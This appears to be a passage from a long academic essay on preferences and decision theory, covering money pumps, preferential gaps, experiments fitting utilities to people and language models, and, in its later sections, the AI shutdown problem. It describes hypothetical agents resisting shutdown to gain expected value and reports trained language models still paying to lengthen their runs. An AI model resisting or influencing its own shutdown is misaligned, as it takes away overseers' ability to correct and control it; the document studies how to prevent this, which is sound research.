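Koch and colleagues discuss an especially clear example. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil devised a counterfactual utility function for a choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a one in six chance of death and the other with a one in seven chance. The function gives half as much credit for surviving the safer game when the more dangerous one would have been fatal as for surviving the more dangerous game when the safer one would have been fatal. If the results of the games are independent, the more dangerous game has the higher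 expected utility, which is absurd.

Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge. If the judge releases people before trial, 83% avoid being arrested again, compared with 86% if the judge demands cash bail. If the results are independent, bail prevents an arrest for 14% of people but causes one for 12%. A judge who gives twice as much weight to the arrests that bail causes as to those it prevents would release people, which is a defensible choice. The agent satisfies the axioms in both cases, but the cases differ in whether we accept its reason for treating the two kinds of harm differently.

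Schwarz rejects Broome's and Gustafsson's rules. Suppose rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, but someone prefers one and pays to get it. Under these rules, that person fails to maximise expected utility. Schwarz thinks it is clearer to say that they choose well given what they want, but want something irrational. This separates choosing badly from having irrational desires, although any objection to the choice still depends on a view about what people should want.

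Dreier instead asks what Maurice cares about. If Maurice imagines having both options and would rather turn down Rome and stay at home than go mountaineering, his preferences may be rational, but they are not if he simply hadn't noticed the cycle.

Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for a different reason. She feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She therefore distinguishes two ways of visiting Rome, and asking her about two ways of staying at home would not reveal this. One would have to ask about each option separately.

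Even so, the agent's actual concerns seem a better limit on how finely outcomes are described than the concerns it is allowed to have. This limit stops people from inventing a concern afterwards to excuse cyclic preferences, and it doesn't require a theory of legitimate desires. But it doesn't exclude a candidate's real dislike of being exploited, and if that dislike is strong enough to make the candidate refuse the dean's offer, the money pump fails.

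### What more detail cannot change

Describing outcomes in more detail doesn't remove preferential gaps. Someone who cannot rank the Fabergé egg and the wedding album may already know everything that matters about both. Dividing each into several outcomes only creates more pairs to rank. Using V(X) doesn't help either, because it requires assigning a number to each lottery, and any two numbers can be ranked.

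Lexical priority causes a similar problem. Dean's proof shows that no utility function can even rank the candy lover's lotteries, so V(X) doesn't exist. If the candy lover minds having risked death, we could describe "two bars, after risking my life" as worse than one bar. This would explain why they refuse to gamble, but it doesn't help with the doctor, whose medicines all carry some risk of death. The doctor would still accept any number of headaches for the smallest reduction in that risk.

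If we included the menu in the description of each outcome, we could still assign utilities that reproduce these agents' choices from any finite menu. But neither the owner of the egg nor the doctor cares about the menu, and the utilities would imply a ranking that the owner doesn't have.

Whether redescription works for the Allais preferences depends on why the agent has them. Suppose someone knew they would forget having turned down the certain million. If only the feeling of regret had made them choose L4, they should now choose L3. If they would still choose L4, they might care about the lost opportunity itself, as Bradley and Stefánsson's agents do. But Buchak's Bob values only the money, and his caution is part of how he pursues it, so adding regret or risk to his outcomes would attribute to him a concern he doesn't have.

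## What the choices of people and language models show

Buchak's Bob, someone who fears regret, and someone who has made a mistake can all make the same Allais choices for different reasons. To learn which explanation is true of real agents, we need evidence about how they choose. But experiments rarely reveal a clear preference. People often give different answers when they face the same question twice, and so do language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. If an agent picks A half the time and B half the time, it might be indifferent, have a preferential gap, or have a preference that noise obscures.

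### Telling a gap from a tie or from noise

The small-improvement argument can be used as a test by improving A slightly, to A+, and offering the choice again. An agent that was indifferent should now always choose A+, while an agent with a gap in its preferences may choose as it did before.

Noise makes the results harder to read. Suppose A and B have the same average utility, and the difference between their errors is normal with a standard deviation of 1. An improvement worth 0.1 then raises the frequency of choosing the better option only from 50% to 54%, which looks much like a gap. It helps to ask for choices between A+ and A as well:

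| | A+ against B | A+ against A |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference between A and B, without noise | Always A+ | Always A+ |
| Gap between B and both versions of A | Either | Always A+ |
| Separate noise in each option | A+ 54% of the time | A+ 54% of the time |
| Noise that A and A+ share | A+ 54% of the time | Nearly always A+ |

Even these choices barely distinguish a gap in an agent's preferences from shared noise, because an agent with a gap might settle each choice by picking one of its utility functions at random. It would then choose exactly like an agent with random utility. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs other evidence, such as whether the agent says it has no preference when given that option, or whether it would rather let a coin decide.

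### People who change their answers

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. Each of ten questions came up several times without warning, mixed in with the others. In one of these repetitions, the students could also pay five cents to let a simulated coin choose for them. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that each would be repeated. Only one randomly chosen answer from these rounds counted for payment.

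When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71% did when the repetitions came in a row. Twenty-nine percent paid for the coin at least once. Almost all the changes were in four questions where neither lottery was clearly better. One of these was a choice between an even chance of $0.50 or $4.50 and a lottery that paid between $1.60 and $2.80.

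If tastes vary with mood or circumstances, they should stay the same for the few seconds between identical questions. When a hard question was repeated several times in a row, students took a median of seven seconds over the first answer and two seconds over each of the others, so they probably did not think the choice through again. Of the 80 students, 18 changed answers only when the repetitions were far apart, which is what we would expect if tastes drift. Another 49 changed answers both when the repetitions were far apart and when they were in a row.

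Indifference explains these results poorly. Exact ties should be rare, and differences in expected utility between the options barely predicted which questions students would answer inconsistently. A questionnaire afterwards asked students why they had changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row. Among the 52 whose replies the coders classified in the same way, 41 said they had done it deliberately and only one said it was because of indifference. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation comes from a wish to randomise, but they acknowledge that the results would also fit a model in which a person's utility function changes with every question, even when the question is repeated.

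An expected utility maximiser who cares only about the money would never pay for the coin. But we can't tell which axiom a student violates by paying for it. The cautious rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues can favour a mixture over both lotteries, which violates independence. A student with a gap in their preferences might also take the coin, because even with the fee, each lottery is worse than the coin on some of the student's utility functions. Some of these choices were surely mistakes, since 4% of the students paid for the coin in a question where one lottery was at least as good as the other on every roll.

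A deliberate choice can also rest on a mistake. One student said that varying the answers would increase the chances of getting more tokens, the experiment's currency. But only one answer counted, so varying them could not raise the average payment above that of the better lottery. Other students spoke of hedging or of balancing safe options against risky ones, which sounds more like caution.

The behaviour also occurs with higher stakes and in choices that don't involve lotteries. With stakes ten times as high, 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology changed their answer to a single question that they knew they would see three times. In choices without lotteries, 34% of 47 students choosing between payments at different dates also changed their answers, as did 42% of 57 students dividing money among themselves and two others. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli,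 2025) replicated the original result and found that the difficulty of the task did not explain it. People randomised more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst results, favoured different options. We would expect this from people who have no settled way to trade those features off.

### Whether noise explains the Allais choices

A quarter of the students in the original experiment also violated independence in questions like Allais's. These students were somewhat more likely to change their answers in a row (a correlation of 0.22), as the cautious rule predicts. But if people's choices vary this much, some apparent violations of independence may be noise.

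The best-tested violation is the common ratio effect, which Koch and colleagues reproduced by adding regret to the outcomes. In a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both chances by four, 65% preferred the chance of 4,000. Errors of a constant size can push choices towards 50% when the chances are scaled down, even without a violation, so Echenique and Tserenjigmid count a violation only when the majority switches sides. By that standard, 41% of 143 experiments in a recent survey show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. If any fall in the frequency of the safer choice counted, 79% would show the effect.

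In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues asked people for valuations instead of choices. They first asked what certain sum would be as good as a given lottery. They then reduced the chances of winning the sum and the lottery prize by the same proportion, and asked what sum would now make the two options equally good. An expected utility maximiser gives the same amount both times. They found no systematic difference between the two amounts, which seemed to overturn decades of evidence.

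Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can distort valuations too. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the dollar amount. An 80% chance of $100 then has an expected utility of 8, the same as a certain $64. If they are asked what certain amount is as good as the gamble, and misjudge the gamble's expected utility by 1, equally often in each direction, they answer $49 or $81, which average $65. When the chances are divided by four, a 20% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $64 both have an expected utility of 2. If they are now asked what prize would make a 25% chance as good as the 20% chance of $100, an error of 1 is four times as large relative to the chance of winning, so they answer $16 or $144, which average $80. The averages differ even though the person's utility function satisfies independence. Other patterns of error could hide a real violation of independence.

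The two kinds of experiment also use different gambles. Researchers who ask for choices usually set the certain sum close to the lottery's average payoff, because otherwise most people choose the same way both times. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent that distorts probabilities, and so violates independence, and its choices reversed in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of payoffs and chances. McGranaghan and colleagues used a wider range of gambles, and when they did ask for choices, the majority switched in the usual direction in 10% of cases and in the opposite direction in another 10%. The common ratio effect therefore seems real, but mostly confined to gambles that are close in value.

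Even a switch by the majority can mislead when an experiment pools many people's choices. Suppose two thirds of a group mildly prefer A, with an expected utility 1 higher than B's, and the rest strongly prefer B, by 8. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, about 56% of choices go to A. Once the chances are divided by four, people with the mild preference choose almost at random, while the rest still nearly always choose B, so only 41% of choices go to the scaled-down version of A. The majority has switched although everyone has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function plus noise. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that pooled choices are informative only if the people in the group share some preferences.

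Pooling different people's choices can also create the appearance of a gap. Si discusses an experiment on snacks in which people chose KitKats over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKats over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. On a single scale of utility, the last figure should be the highest. The pattern could mean that chocolate and fruit snacks are hard to compare, but it would also arise if everyone had a fixed ranking and 39% of people liked fruit snacks best. Differences between people explained the data better than difficult comparisons did, in this experiment and in a second one that Si examined.

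We can't judge whether a choice is rational by how often people make it, because most people might share a mistake and a rare preference might be reasonable. If nobody had ever made the Allais choices, Buchak's argument that they are permissible would be no better or worse. The experiments matter to that argument only where they show why people choose as they do.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

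Researchers can ask a language model far more questions than they could ask a person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world at a time, asked a model which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, counted how often the model chose each outcome, and fitted a Thurstonian random utility model to the counts. They concluded that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger and more capable models have more coherent ones. Some of the rankings were disturbing, such as one that placed the lives of people from some countries above those of people from others.

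In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this conclusion by making the options better or worse. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and used a language model to write three better and three worse versions of each. They then compared the original and its six variants with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent agent should never become less likely to choose an outcome over the same alternative as the outcome gets better.

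When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But against a fixed alternative, their choices kept to that order through all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases. A model might choose A+ over A and A over B, but then choose B over A+. The table shows how often the order held for six models, with and without written reasoning before the answer:

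| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Size did not help consistently, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions.

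These scores are hard to interpret because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the curves rose overall, and a line that never reversed direction fitted them closely (an average R² of 0.93). The measure can also overrate a model. A model whose choices did not change with the improvements would pass, because a flat line never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and its curves were notably flat.

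The reversals might also come from gaps in the models' preferences. Suppose a model cannot rank B against either A or A+, but must choose in each case, and small differences in wording decide the choice. It will sometimes choose A over B and B over A+, although it has no cyclic preference. Consistent with this, the order held least often, about 40% of the time, for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, where values conflict, and most often for outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That could produce either gaps or contradictory preferences, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two because it had no "no preference" option.

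### What a forced choice hides

Forcing a choice can make a preferential gap look like noise. Suppose a language model has a preferential gap between x and y and always picks whichever comes first when it has to answer. If an experimenter averages over both orders, x wins half the time, as if the two were tied.

Suppose the model also has a gap between y and a slightly better x+, but always prefers x+ to x. Thurstone's formula can fit all these answers by giving y a large standard deviation and both versions of x very small ones. With a standard deviation of 1 for y and x+ worth 0.1 more than x, x+ beats y 54% of the time but beats x almost always. However, this fit represents the gap as random variation in how much the model values y.

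Offering a neutral answer can remove a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the value of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, its answers ranked the countries, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o valued all the lives equally.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when they compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. These neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the total, depending on the model. The researchers ranked each model's values twice, once from these abstract comparisons and once from its choices in concrete dilemmas, where it had to pick a side. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it also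 had to pick a side in the abstract comparisons, and about 0.7 when it could answer them neutrally. Its forced answers had probably mixed firm preferences with arbitrary ones.

When the models could be neutral in the dilemmas too, many were neutral so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. But a neutral answer doesn't prove there is a gap. "Equal Preference" describes indifference, and "Depends" is a sensible reply when someone asks whether truthfulness matters more than privacy without describing a situation. A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would offer neutral answers and also improve one option in small steps to see whether the model stays neutral.

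Some models also fill in gaps in other people's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a partial list of someone's preferences and asked about pairs of options, including some that the list left unranked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often ranked those pairs anyway, for example by counting how many other options each one beat. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake and called pairs incomparable when the list implied a ranking. An assistant that made the first mistake while trading for the owner of the Fabergé egg would make trades based on a preference the owner doesn't have.

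Averaging answers over many questions can produce a ranking that none of the separate answers contain. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and sanctity. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, which varied in the severity of the violations and the order of the options. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they did not need to repeat any question.

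Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking when an answer counted as a preference if its probability was at least one half. Only 8 did when the threshold was 90%, and only 13 fitted a random mixture of rankings. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. But when answers were averaged over each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. All five models answered without reasoning first, and they might have been more consistent if they had reasoned. Even so, a coherent utility function fitted to averaged answers is weak evidence that the model had coherent preferences in any one setting.

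### Testing the axioms one at a time

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (*Sparks of Rationality*, 2026) tested language models on particular axioms instead of fitting a utility function. They found that models that reason before answering violate completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence less often. Fewer violations are not always better, because an agent that leaves two options unranked violates completeness even if it has good reason to do so.

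Reasoning may help because it lets a model calculate. When Qwen3-4B, a small model, reasoned about a choice between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain sum. When told to act afraid, it almost never gambled. Its consistency may therefore come from applying a textbook rule unless a prompt suggests otherwise, rather than from settled preferences about risk.

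Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. The models' choices were transitive, or very nearly so, and the models rejected investments that had both lower returns and higher risk. They scored worst on tests of whether irrelevant changes affected their preferences. Moving an option elsewhere on the menu, or adding a clearly inferior third option, could change how strongly a model favoured one investment over another. These changes affected the model's choice mainly when the options were almost tied.

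Two of the measures are named after von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but test something else. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness by whether the model replies with an option on the menu, so a model with a gap in its preferences passes as long as it picks something. They measure continuity by whether choices respond smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk, but the axiom concerns mixtures with arbitrarily small probabilities, and, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, continuity conditions have no content for a finite set of options. An agent like the candy lover, who refuses any risk of death, could therefore get a perfect score for continuity.

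### Utilities that predict choices but not effort

If a fitted utility function describes a model's preferences, it should help predict what the model does when it isn't choosing between outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. Each model first chose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and public policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

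The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. In each prompt, the researchers promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text was selected as the best. They compared 8,400 pairs of texts in which one promised outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of language models, which did not know what had been promised, picked the better text in each pair. Excluding ties, the text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

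The models were able to write better when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well. The resulting texts won 76.8% of comparisons with texts written without that encouragement. Promised outcomes could also affect quality, as texts written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no cause.

A model that wanted the higher-ranked outcome and believed the promise would have had a reason to try harder for it. The simplest explanation is that the rankings describe how these models answer questions about outcomes, and that the models do not pursue those outcomes during other tasks. Alternatively, the models may not have believed the promise, or the instructions alone may have determined how hard they tried.

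## Whether capable agents would become expected utility maximisers

Even if rationality permits cyclic preferences or preferential gaps, a capable agent might not keep them. If having them makes the agent worse off in any way, the agent has a reason to change them, and so do the people who build it. Most of the debate concerns artificial agents, because developers can change an AI system's preferences through training and the system might also change its own.

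### The argument from competence

In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky asks why an artificial intelligence would care that expected utility is popular in textbooks. A common answer is that it would care about not losing what it wants. Harris's *Summary* attributes this answer to Steve Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2008. It also sets out three claims that would let us predict how AI will behave: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximisers do.

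AI systems might avoid exploitation because many pressures favour competence. Developers work to make systems more capable, customers and investors abandon weaker ones, and AI systems increasingly help to train their successors. If accepting a series of losing trades makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems less likely to do so.

Harris is summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, who rejects all three claims. Avoiding exploitation does not require continuity, because the closest thing to a money pump against violations of continuity involves no sure loss. Bales imagines an AI that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and so gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of such suffering. A swindler could promise it an infinite benefit for £100, but the AI would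 have to consider whether paying him was the best way to pursue infinite value with £100. It probably would not be, because the swindler is probably lying.

Bales also doubts that competence removes every exploitable preference. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. This is weak evidence about AI, because a company can't retrain its directors. A more convincing argument is that removing every exploitable preference may not be worth the effort. To run a money pump, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods involved. Such a person could often use fraud or better information instead, and satisfying the axioms protects against neither. The effort spent on removing a cycle could have gone into teaching the system about finance. Calculating expected utility exactly also becomes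 impractical as descriptions of the world become more detailed.

An AI that trains its own successor may have a further reason to preserve a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will swap C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

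Bales rejects the third claim because any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes may include every detail.

Bales concludes that the pressure for competence probably moves AI closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations it often meets and where exploitation is a real risk, but need not make it a full expected utility maximiser. That seems right for cyclic preferences. The argument that this pressure would remove preferential gaps is weaker still, since an agent that follows Petersen's rule has gaps and never accepts a loss it could foresee. Someone who expects gaps to disappear needs to show that they disadvantage the agent in some other way.

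### A committee whose members can veto

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences misses gains it could have made. They start from Wentworth's earlier model, which treats such an agent as a committee. Each member has a utility function, and the committee trades what it has for something else only if no member objects. This resembles the multi-utility representation, with one member for each utility function.

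In *Why Not Subagents?*, the committee consists of John and David, who share a pizza. These made-up utilities fit their tastes:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 0 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee therefore has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

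Suppose the committee gets one offer each evening. On half the evenings it has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half it has anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both members use their vetoes, John's average utility is 0.5 and David's is 1. If they agree in advance not to veto these swaps, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which raises John's average to 1 and David's to 1.5.

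This simple agreement can fail when one offer is more common than the other. Suppose the committee starts with mushroom on only 20% of evenings and with anchovy on the other 80%. David would then lose by giving up his veto completely. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to give it up with some probability, settled by a single random draw before any offers arrive:

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
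|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| John gives his up, and David gives his up with probability ¼ | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The last agreement doesn't change the overall chance of anchovy. It only replaces a 20% chance of mushroom with a 20% chance of pepperoni, which both members prefer. They can see that both gain without putting their utilities on a common scale.

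After the draw, a single utility function fits the committee's choices. With probability ¼, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Otherwise, it ranks pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom and never swaps between pepperoni and anchovy, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as a tie. They argue that the same method works whenever an agent prefers B to A and has a gap between C and each of A and B. In their view, an agent with such gaps has a reason to bind itself to more complete preferences, and this process stops only when the agent maximises a utility function.

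### What the agreement depends on

The agreement has to be binding because one member always regrets it after the draw. John's average falls from 0.2 to 0 if David keeps his veto, and David's falls from 1.6 to 1.2 if he loses it.

The members must also have similar beliefs about which offers will come. If John thinks mushroom evenings are common and David thinks they are rare, they may be unable to agree on a probability. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that side bets might help. Their argument also assumes that the members consider only the current swap when they trade but all future swaps when they sign, which they admit is an odd combination. It makes more sense if someone else, such as a designer, sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent in advance.

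Thornley replied in a comment that an agent with foresight can get the gain without filling its gaps. If the agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it can make both swaps, because all its utility functions rank pepperoni above mushroom. An agent that doesn't foresee the offer of pepperoni will miss this gain, but it also won't see any reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead and still not know which offers it will get.

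John and David's evenings show why Wentworth's answer matters. They get only one offer an evening, so no series of swaps leads from mushroom to pepperoni. But a single agent with their two utility functions could choose a policy for all evenings at once, such as the randomised one in the last row of the table. If it knows how common each offer is, it can gain as much as the committee does and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Gaps in preferences therefore cause losses mainly for agents that can't choose policies in this way.

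Someone watching this agent might still take it for an expected utility maximiser. If David's utility counts twice as much as John's, anchovy and pepperoni both score 4 and mushroom scores 1, and the randomised policy maximises the expected score. The difference would appear only if the offers changed. A maximiser would have to keep the same weights, while an agent with gaps in its preferences could adopt a policy that fits different weights.

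### Gaps that designers want

Some researchers want to build AI systems with preferential gaps because these might solve the shutdown problem. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent or cause the request, and otherwise does its job well.

Complete preferences make it difficult to keep an agent neutral about when it is shut down. An agent that is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one has no reason to influence the timing. But if the long run becomes even slightly better, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown, and if the short run becomes slightly better, the agent may seek shutdown. An agent with a preferential gap between the two runs still prefers neither after a slight improvement to one of them.

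*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips to making four if it will be shut down at the same time either way, but have no preference between any two runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

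An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be no use. Thornley argues that this won't happen, because a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, every length keeps some probability, so it faces a choice between lotteries over the same lengths. Suppose it has these two options:

| | Shutdown after step 1 | Shutdown after step 2 | Average number of paperclips |
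|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares its options separately for each of the two lengths of time it might run before shutdown. Resisting uses up resources worth one paperclip, so allowing shutdown is better for both lengths, and the agent allows it. This works even if nobody wanted the agent to have its goal.

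Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up resources to make one length more likely than another. Similarly, a customer with no preference between the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to fix the spin.

The proof works only if the agent lacks preferences between lotteries over different lengths, as well as between the runs themselves. Thornley derives this partly from Negative Dominance, which conflicts with independence in the case of Mira's marbles and matchsticks. Someone who thinks Mira should take the coin toss can't assume that every competent agent satisfies Negative Dominance. Developers could instead train the agent directly to lack these preferences between lotteries, as Thornley also suggests.

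Thornley adds a stronger rule to let the agent make long-term investments. For runs of each length, the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it has a utility function for that length. It adds up the expected utilities for all possible lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose one action earns $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. If each dollar has the same utility in the short run and the long run, the first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 across the two runs and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

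The agent would make the same choice even if it had a 99% chance of being shut down before the investment paid off. Its trainers could give less weight to long runs, but those weights would not change with the probabilities.

### Training for neutrality

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried the idea on simple agents that collect coins in a grid. The agent is put in the same grid many times, and it earns less for a coin if it has often chosen a run of the same length before. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can only vary the length reliably by choosing at random.

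Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied this method to language models and to neural networks trained on similar grids. They scored each agent on how evenly it chose between lengths and how close it came to the best possible result for the length it chose. On new grids, the networks chose fairly evenly and scored 11% or 18% higher on the second measure than conventionally trained networks, depending on the training algorithm. The conventionally trained networks did better on the training grids, so the randomness may have prevented overfitting.

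The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained them on multiple-choice questions in which each answer led to a run of known length. They then tested the models on new questions of this kind, and on questions where the model could give up some of its score to make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible length, so a neutral agent would never do it.

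| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying for a longer run | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The training included no questions about paying, so the models generalised in the direction the theory predicts. But neutrality requires the agent never to pay, and Qwen would still pay about 30% of the time if it chose according to these probabilities. Llama also became less likely to lengthen its run when doing so was better for every length, which suggests it had partly learned to avoid anything that affected shutdown.

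### The cost in usefulness

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that these agents can score perfectly on the researchers' measure of usefulness while achieving much less than other agents. The measure compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or a hundred in a long one. A conventional agent chooses the long run and collects a hundred. A neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it scores perfectly because it collects as many coins as possible for each length of run. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you should evade tax because, whether or not you end up in jail, you will be richer if you don't pay. That argument ignores the fact that evading tax makes you more likely to go to jail.

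Thornley can reply that a competent agent in the real world wouldn't choose at random in this way, because every run length would have some probability whatever the agent did. But it would still give nothing up for a longer run, even when its user wanted one. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown means 0.6 fewer paperclips on average. Whether the design is worth that loss depends on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown.

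Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't settle whether capable agents would become expected utility maximisers. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then take the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. Such an agent could have complete preferences and maximise expected utility. But it has to care about harm or about what people want, while Thornley's design is meant to work even if the agent cares about neither.

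### Learning from people who cannot choose

Benavoli and colleagues model an AI whose only aim is to maximise a person's utility, but which has to learn from the person's choices what they want. It can carry out a proposal, do nothing or defer to the person, who then either allows the proposal or switches the AI off.

Suppose the AI thinks a proposal is equally likely to gain the person 10 or lose them 10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Letting the person decide first is worth 5 if they never make mistakes, because they will stop the harmful proposals. If they make the wrong decision 30% of the time, deferring to them is still worth 2. But an AI that is certain the person will gain 10 expects only 7 from deferring to someone who makes that many mistakes, so it acts at once. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the AI always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person. If the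 person makes mistakes, the AI stays under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want.

Preferential gaps can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say that they can't compare the answers. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an AI that assumes people have a complete ranking will treat this person as irrational. If the AI concludes that the person's decisions are no better than chance, it will expect to gain nothing by deferring to them in the example.

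Their remedy is to let people select more than one option and to learn several utility functions. In one simulation, a person had two utility functions, which gave three options the values (9.5, 3.1), (7.3, 1.8) and (9.1, 8.9). The person chose the first option over the second but, when offered the first and third, selected both. From 100 such choices, the AI learned two functions that fitted the person's choices.

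These results depend on the strong assumptions that both sides know the statistical distribution of the person's possible utilities and errors, and that the AI has no goals of its own. Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where the AI does have its own goals.

### Putting an instruction first

For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues use lexical priority instead of gaps. They first assume that the value of the AI's task and the value of shutting down add up. Under that assumption, no fixed value for shutting down makes the AI stop when told to and keep working otherwise. If completing a task is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 8, the AI keeps working even when someone tells it to stop, and if shutting down is worth 12, it stops even when nobody has asked.

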